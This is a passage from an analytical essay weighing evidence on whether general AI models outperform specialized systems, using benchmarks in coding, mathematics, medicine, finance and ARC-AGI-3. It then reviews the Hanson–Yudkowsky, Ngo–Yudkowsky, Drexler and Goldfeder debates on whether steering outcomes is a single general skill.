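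Specialized training helped a small model much more. A version of Nemotron that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time rose from 21.7% to 48.5%, passing the much larger general Nemotron. A year earlier, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues had reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems by putting a general open model inside a hand-designed procedure for grouping and ranking programs (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025).

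### From olympiad provers to general reasoning models

The change was quicker in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two purpose-built Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

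At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contestants' time limit. The problems change each year, so these scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. The Gemini entry was partly specialized, because Google had given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on olympiad problems. Purpose-built systems had also improved. Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle solved five of the 2025 problems with proofs that a computer can check, which for some purposes are more useful than proofs that judges have read.

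Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Zheng and colleagues at Google reported 48% on Tier 4 for their AI co-mathematician, a group of AI agents built to assist research mathematicians. In September, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported 97.6% for OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

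The two scores come from different versions of the test, so they don't establish that another general model has overtaken a specialized system. Epoch corrected the problem set in June after finding many errors. The earlier version probably lowered scores, because a wrong answer key marks correct solutions as mistakes. The co-mathematician also uses general models, which were older than Astra. A fair test of the specialized design would be to run it with Astra and see whether the score changed.

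### Doctors' questions and financial reports

Two recent studies of medical AI reached opposite conclusions. One, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared general models with two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool. *Nature Medicine* published it in 2026. According to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing-exam questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools scored just over 60%. The general models also did better on questions that doctors had asked in practice.

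In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The 620 main questions came from doctors who used OpenEvidence, and each physician judged questions in their own specialty. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each system won on accuracy minus the percentage it lost.

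| System | Wins minus losses on accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. Feng and colleagues do not work for OpenEvidence, but the company had an interest in the result, supplied the questions and emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, about 1% of whom finished it. The questions in the *Nature Medicine* study came from a hospital's or company's ChatGPT account, which might have favoured the general models.

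The source of the questions cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Feng and colleagues also tested 187 questions from HealthBench, and physicians still preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy by 14 points. The grading method probably matters a good deal. HealthBench normally scores an answer against a list of criteria, while Feng's physicians chose between two answers and tended to think the longer one was more accurate. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. The products had also changed between the studies.

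Neither study is conclusive. A reviewer wrote in the *Peer Review File* that the first version of the *Nature Medicine* paper had "fundamental flaws", although the journal later published the paper. Spichak, a correspondent for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, points out that there is little evidence on whether either kind of system improves patient outcomes.

OpenEvidence is itself a language model, so these studies mostly test extra medical training and engineering. Comparing models of similar size gives a better idea of what the medical training adds. *Medmarks* (2026) tested 61 models, and general models from the largest companies ranked highest on questions with checkable answers. The medical model Baichuan M3 and the general model Qwen3 both have 235 billion parameters. Their win rates on those questions were almost equal, at 0.598 for Baichuan M3 and 0.603 for Qwen3, but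 Baichuan M3 led 0.568 to 0.516 on open-ended questions.

Medical training seems to help most when the model has to be small. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Google's medical model MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, beat two larger general models, though the four best models were all general. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison and lost only a little of its general ability. A clinic that wants to run a model on its own computer has good reason to choose a specialized model, even if a larger general one would score higher.

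General models can also do badly on narrow medical tasks, such as matching the terms in a text to entries in a standard medical vocabulary. This task requires the exact code that the vocabulary uses for a disease, which a model may not know even if it knows what the disease is. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that general models had low accuracy on this task and often made entries up, while models trained for it did better.

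In 2023, a general language model overtook a specialized one on medical licensing-exam questions. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, scored 86.5% that spring. By November, Microsoft researchers had reached 90.2% with the general model GPT-4 and a prompting method they named Medprompt. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Medprompt finds similar solved examples for each question, has the model write out its reasoning, and combines its answers over shuffled lists of options. Only the examples contain medical knowledge. Google's Med-Gemini, a specialized version of a newer model, then scored 91.1%.

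Finance followed a similar course. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on text that was about half financial. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later in 2023, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much better than BloombergGPT at answering questions about company reports, though slightly worse at picking out names. But GPT-4 was a stronger model in general, and nobody trained a second GPT-4 on Bloomberg's data to see what it would add, so the comparison doesn't show that the financial text was useless. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* gives the same warning about its own results, in which most medical models failed to beat the best general ones.

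### Tables, molecules and forecasts

Specialized designs have held up better where the data are not mainly text. In an experiment described in Rezaee's review, removing the language model from three forecasting systems generally did not make their forecasts worse, and the smaller systems trained and ran up to a thousand times faster. Systems that kept the language model but with random settings in place of its learned ones also did as well as the originals, so what the model had learned from text did not help with forecasting.

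That is strong evidence about those three systems, but two of them used GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a current model could do.

The results for other kinds of data are more mixed.

- **Tables.** Language models do well when there are only a handful of examples to learn from, probably because they know what a column heading such as "blood pressure" means. With more examples, methods that build many small decision trees overtake them at much lower cost.
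- **Graphs.** A network of connections stays the same if someone renames its points, and specialized networks give the same answer either way by design. Language models often do not, even when they can explain the principle.
- **Chemistry.** MoLFormer, a transformer trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of symbols, beat networks designed around molecular structure on several tasks. Smaller models of this kind lose track of rings and branches.
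- **Proteins.** Researchers who began with models of the amino-acid sequence alone later added information about the protein's three-dimensional shape.

MoLFormer was specialized too, since it learned only about molecules. It had no built-in assumption about their structure and made up for that with an enormous amount of data, so it is a good example of the bitter lesson but not of a general model outperforming a specialized one.

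Rezaee's conclusion that language models have not generally replaced specialized designs is reasonable, but the review has limits. He screened the papers alone, and a second rater who checked the screening rule agreed with him only moderately. The review is a preprint, as are about 40% of the works it cites. Of the 12 comparisons he relies on most, only four report or control the amount of computation. In four of the 12, one side had information the other lacked. He also found no study that enlarges a language model and a specialized model together and measures whether the gap between them closes.

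### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

A developer can also change the software around the model, which engineers call a *harness*, without changing the model itself. The harness controls what input the model receives at each step and what actions it can take. Both o1-ioi's procedure and GenCorrect are harnesses written for contests, but a harness need not contain anything about the task.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, reports the model's scores with two different harnesses.

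| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and summarizes the history when it gets long. OpenAI had already tried both additions on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without the additions, Sol had to work out the game again at every move, and it could no longer see its oldest moves as the record grew.

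Both additions are general methods rather than domain knowledge, because neither contains a fact about any game and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. By contrast, o1-ioi's procedure was built for programming contests, where a system can test many candidate programs and submit a few, and it would make no sense in a puzzle game. The additions do suit OpenAI's models in particular, because OpenAI trains them to work with their earlier reasoning available. The standard harness removes something Astra has learned to rely on, although ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage without it.

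Extra spending does not explain the gain, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. Memory may also explain why Astra did better in the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. That harness discards private reasoning, so a model that does all its thinking in visible notes loses less.

The choice of harness can easily distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had itself compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still a very large gain for two models released in the same year.

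In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Nobody supplied this domain knowledge, which is useless outside that game. Korf's program did something similar for the Rubik's Cube, though Korf had given it the rules and the goal.

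### Unequal computation, leaked answers and borrowed tools

The winner of a comparison may simply have used more computation. That usually favours the general model, as with GPT-4 and BloombergGPT, but Nvidia's olympiad entry shows that a specialized system can have more computation available during the competition. How to account for this difference depends on the question. A hospital cares about the price of an answer, while researchers who want to know whether specialization helps would have to give both systems the same amount of computation, which few did in these comparisons.

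General models also tend to benefit more from leaked test questions, because they have read so much. Licensing-exam questions have been on the internet for years. Rezaee recounts that Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables, first seemed to beat specialized methods by 5 to 15 percentage points. Other researchers then found that its training data overlapped with the tests, and that the model it was built from, when trained to follow instructions but not on tables, reached 92% of its accuracy. A separate audit found leaks in four of eight widely used sets of tables. Live contests and unpublished games are much less prone to leaks, so the results from the 2026 olympiad and ARC-AGI-3 deserve more trust than exam scores.

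General models increasingly call on specialized tools too. MLE-STAR, a system Rezaee describes, uses a language model to find, combine and refine machine-learning methods, and it won medals in 64% of the data-science competitions in its test. Rezaee does not count this as replacing specialized methods, because they still do the calculation. He is right if the question is what the language model computes. The distinction matters less for steering outcomes, since a person who hires an accountant still gets the tax return done. But the tool has to exist, or the model has to be able to build it, as Astra did in the maze game.

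### Which of these tasks involve steering

General models have caught up with specialized systems fastest where people have written a lot about the task and answers are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics. In these fields, the advantage of extra training or a hand-written procedure has often lasted only until the next strong general model came out. Specialized systems have kept their lead longer in forecasting, in working with large tables and medical codes, and wherever a model has to be small or cheap.

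Most of this evidence is about prediction or answering questions. Weather forecasts don't affect the weather, and the doctors in both medical studies judged text, not the treatment of patients. The programming olympiad is closer to steering outcomes when a system gets its scores and tries again, as Nvidia's did, but the system can affect only its next submission.

Only the ARC-AGI-3 games involve steering throughout, because each action changes the situation and the player has to discover the goal. With memory and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. This is some of the best evidence so far that one trained system can steer in settings that are new to it. However, the games are small and predictable, and their goals are fixed. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar puzzles, but outsiders can't check this.

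ARC-AGI-3 doesn't compare general models with a specialized system, because nobody can build one for a game they haven't seen. Stockfish in chess and KataGo in Go are specialized systems for steering outcomes, but none of these studies measured a general model against either.

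## What the history has been taken to show about steering outcomes

People who agree about most of this history have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Some think that steering outcomes is largely one skill, and that a system trained hard enough in one field will learn to do it in the others. Others expect each field to need its own skill, or expect broad ability to be spread over many narrow systems. Each conclusion depends on an assumption that the history does not establish.

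### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where ability comes from

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into a mind's *architecture*, or basic design, separated existing programs from human-level ones. Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from *content*, the facts, techniques and tools that a whole society accumulates, so no small project could get far ahead of everyone else.

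One of Hanson's historical cases was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights were not enough for a team to race ahead, because most tools also take "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

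Yudkowsky preferred a different precedent. Humans outcompete animals that have been adapting for far longer, and he attributed this to the architecture of the human brain. Hanson saw the brain's advantage as a one-time gain that let culture accumulate. He imagined a group of people with better-designed brains living alone in a forest, and said the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has much more to build on.

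Each theory can explain both precedents. A brain that can absorb culture and a culture worth absorbing may each be of little use without the other, and neither man had a case in which one changed while the other stayed the same.

Hanson also defended Cyc, and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge in some new form. Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought Cyc would turn out to contain knowledge about a few simple mathematical objects and none about the real world. The leading AI systems have since worked without Cyc's knowledge, and by 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might hold too little information or have it in the wrong format.

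Cyc's failure counts less against Hanson's wider view, because language models also depend on an enormous amount of human content. But his conclusion that ability will stay spread across many people and firms also assumes that no single system can absorb most of that content. Language models have already absorbed a large part of what people have written down. They have had much less access to unwritten knowledge, such as how to calm a crying baby or run a team of scientists. Hanson's assumption would be false if a single system could quickly learn that too.

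### The 2017 exchange about AlphaGo Zero

After DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it supported his side of the debate with Hanson. The program used none of the Go knowledge that humans had built up over centuries, and it played better without it. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to believe that the need for such knowledge would prevent rapid gains in many fields at once. He granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. But he argued that if progress had to be slow and specific to each domain even with general intelligence, then progress without it should not look like this.

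Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most real problems still take a complicated combination of tools, so he thought a single new tool could not be much evidence either way.

The result does count against the view that a superhuman Go program needs human Go knowledge. But Yudkowsky's argument for rapid gains in many fields at once assumes that a general algorithm will produce general competence, and AlphaGo Zero's network could play only Go. A weaker assumption, that the algorithm could master one field after another, fails wherever a system cannot easily practise. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, saying that someone might now claim that some facts about the real world are very hard to learn, even for a mind that gets through centuries of human-style learning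 in three days. He asked people who believed this to write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

### Attempts to keep score

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written soon after GPT-4 came out, compares the two men's predictions with what had happened since.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | The essay's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
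| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes; a human-level mind could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer | No | Hanson |
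| Can the right architecture do without most human content? | Yes | No | Unclear |

The essay puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, but readers scored some rows differently. One commenter objected that two language models cannot exchange what they know, except by training on each other's output. Another thought Yudkowsky won most clearly on very general architectures, and Hanson on computing power and large investments. A different reader of the debate argued that deep learning contradicts both men's models, in different ways.

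Most of the rows are about how AI projects compete, so only the last one bears much on steering. In that row, the essay contrasts AlphaGo Zero with GPT-4, which learned from a large share of all human writing, and with DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which needed human games to get started. The essay says OpenAI's Dota 2 program needed human games too, but that program learned by playing against itself, with rewards that people designed to guide it. The reader who thought deep learning fits neither side has a good case. One fairly simple design now covers many fields, which Yudkowsky says is more generality than he had argued for, but it does so by absorbing human content with immense computing power, as Hanson would expect.

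The essay's author thought nobody could yet score another of the book's claims. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI to replace a person in one demanding job, such as biology research, without building something that could learn many other jobs. Language models that write software can also do many other things, but their developers trained them on nearly everything from the start, so their breadth may have nothing to do with their skill at software.

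### Red cars and blue cars

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky discussed this claim in September 2021, in online conversations that MIRI hosted. Ngo asked whether an AI could understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that is very good at driving red cars but cannot drive blue ones. A developer could train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to, because the patterns that training finds for driving red cars would be very close to those for driving blue ones.

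His case for thinking that different fields are like cars of different colours goes roughly like this.

1. A hard task is a search for actions whose results score well.
2. In any field, that search involves predicting consequences, setting subgoals, noticing obstacles and finding ways round them.
3. Training on a hard enough task produces these abilities in a general form, because the general form is what solves the task.
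4. The system can then use them in fields where nobody trained it.

Mathematics fits the second step, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Science fits it even better, because designing an experiment is already a small steering problem. The scientist looks for a set-up whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Rohin Shah, summarizing the conversation in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), reported Yudkowsky's view that reasoning from consequences is the simplest way to get any plan that would greatly change the world, and therefore the way developers will find first.

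A formula that Goldfeder and colleagues cite shows why correcting errors might matter in every domain. If a system makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step and can never recover from one, its chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate, that is 37% for 100 steps but only 0.7% for 500. If the system notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its chance of completing 500 steps rises to 61%. Goldfeder and colleagues instead use the formula to argue that language models are brittle over long tasks, but that is true only of a model that can't repair its mistakes. For Yudkowsky's argument, the calculation means that any long task, whatever the subject, puts strong pressure on a system to learn to repair its mistakes.

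The history supports the first two steps fairly well. The General Problem Solver used one procedure for logic, calculus and river crossings, but it achieved little without a list of the differences that mattered in each subject. This need for subject knowledge weakens the third step, because Yudkowsky has to assume that most of the difficulty of steering lies in what fields share. His car comparison depends on that assumption, since colour makes no difference to driving. A lawsuit and a drug trial differ in ways that do affect how to steer them, and someone who thought skills were mostly separate would compare them to a car and a sailing boat instead.

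Yudkowsky's assumption would be false if a system became far better than people at long, difficult projects in one field and remained poor at planning in others, even after learning the relevant facts. The experiments in which small agents improved greatly where they trained and hardly at all elsewhere are only weak evidence against the assumption, because he is talking about systems at least as capable as the best human experts.

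### Ngo's doubts

Yudkowsky himself made an exception for proving theorems. He thought an AI might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by memorizing a huge number of fairly shallow patterns, guided by a search like AlphaZero's, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He expected few other valuable tasks to allow this. AlphaProof later worked in much this way at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and general language models then did well at the same contest by writing ordinary proofs. So at least one hard task can be solved by either narrow or broad methods, and success at it doesn't show which kind a system has used.

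Ngo thought such exceptions might be common. GPT-3 could do some reasoning without pursuing goals much, which he took as evidence that reasoning and pursuing goals are not tightly linked. He agreed, though, that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 was mostly memorized shallow patterns, and suspected that making it larger would not be enough to produce general intelligence.

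Ngo also said that human generality may have unusual causes. Genes can pass on very little of what parents know, so each person has to learn about the world from scratch, and people evolved in environments where they had to act all day to survive. Training a neural network need not involve either. He suggested that keeping track of a plan over weeks might be a separate skill. If so, an AI trained only on experiments lasting a few hours could reason very well and still forget what it was doing after a month. Yudkowsky recalled that one language model had learned from passages of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, but would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

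Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily a mind could have one without the other. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work will also assume that the abilities must occur together, and Yudkowsky agreed. He said that someone who had never heard of the separate brain areas for sight and hearing would be more likely to assume that any mind must have both. Ignorance can therefore produce errors in either direction, so the argument is no reason to favour one side.

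In his notes, Nate Soares, who moderated, identified a further gap in Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky's conclusions require that the *least* capable system that could do something important will reason about consequences in a general way, which is a stronger claim than that a sufficiently capable system will do so. When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again, Ngo traced the disagreement to Yudkowsky's early writing on self-improvement, which he thought had relied too heavily on an abstraction. Hanson had made much the same complaint in 2008.

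### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to have broad capability without a broadly capable agent. He set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and, more briefly, in workshop slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). He argues that AI systems come from research and development and perform tasks. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it. Eventually there is a service for almost any task, including developing new services. Drexler considers this whole arrangement to be general intelligence, and an agent to be just one of the products it can supply.

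*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes each service as delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a service might translate a contract by tomorrow for a fixed price and then stop.

Drexler's picture fits much of the history better than Yudkowsky's. DeepMind's algorithm for Atari games produced 49 separate players, and IBM's speech group applied its formula to translation but had to train a new system. In both cases a general method produced narrow systems, as Drexler expects automated development to do.

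But he also has to assume that people can divide large projects into bounded tasks without losing anything essential. In a campaign to get a bill through parliament, for example, one service might draft the text, another predict the votes and a third write speeches. If a key supporter then changes her mind, someone or something has to recognize that the whole plan needs to change. If a person does this, the person is still doing the steering, and a service that did it would need the skill whose generality is in dispute. Dendral's builders discussed a similar design, in which a switch chooses among a set of specialists, but a switch that also has to revise the plan is no longer simple.

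Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), thought the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Another critic objected that even if services could do all the productive work an agent could, an owner who simply wants more money has reason to pay for an agent to pursue that aim in any way it can, with little supervision. Drexler's assumption would fail in practice if buyers generally preferred such agents, or if one agent did long projects much better than a team of services.

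Drexler has since written that his model still fits well in the abstract, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. Language models do complicate it, because a company can sell one as a hundred bounded services that all run on the same broad network. The limits then apply to each task, not to what the system can do.

### Proteins and laundry

In a 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, accept the bitter lesson but still argue for specialization. They say that as computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but that the system will still do better if it works only on proteins. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for that task. They doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry could match it.

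A system can do without hand-written knowledge and still be specialized, as AlphaGo Zero shows. AlphaFold is a less clear example because its designers chose parts of its network with proteins in mind, so we can't tell from its success how much specializing helped and how much knowledge about proteins did. Nobody has compared it with a general system that had the same data and computation. It also predicts the shapes of proteins and does not steer outcomes.

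Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from selection. A generalist organism never has the ideal traits for any one environment, and a firm that falls below its market's standard disappears. Similarly, they expect people to abandon AI models that are too expensive or inaccurate for the job in favour of ones that fit it better.

This depends on how much training in one task helps with another. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training one model on 1,000 tasks, or $1 million per task. If only 1% of the spending on the other tasks helps with proteins, the model has the equivalent of about $11 million of protein training. A $1 million specialist would probably lose to it. A $1 billion specialist should win easily, but few tasks justify spending that much. If the tasks interfere with one another, the general model does worse than its $1 million share would suggest. Economic pressure therefore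 favours narrow systems only where tasks have very little in common or where one task is worth an enormous investment. If cheap general models kept beating the specialists people could afford, that would show the selection argument was wrong.

Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that some large models send each query to only part of their network, which they count as specialization inside a system that merely looks general. That may be a good description of how such a model works, but for someone deciding whether the model is safe to release, it is still one system with many abilities.

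### Are human brains general?

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution fitted humans for tasks that mattered to survival, and that people fail to notice how much lies outside that range. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can beat him.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that this view confuses general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. In their view the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because the brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither general nor universal. They argue that even if the brain could in principle compute anything, people have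 limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

That answer works against a claim about every computable task, but less well against the idea that people have a general skill for the tasks they care about. Carlsen can't outplay a computer, but he could learn to run a company or argue a case, and Stockfish could not. Hassabis's point is limited too, because what a brain could learn with unlimited time tells us little about whether skill in one field makes it quicker to learn another. If practice in each field left a person a beginner in the next, his argument would not help the case for one steering skill.

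Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal closer to Hassabis's view than their criticism of him suggests. They want AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and they would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. Such a system might be specialized at any given moment. But if it could learn to hack in an afternoon, a company that wanted it to design drugs and never break into computers could not rely on its not yet knowing how.
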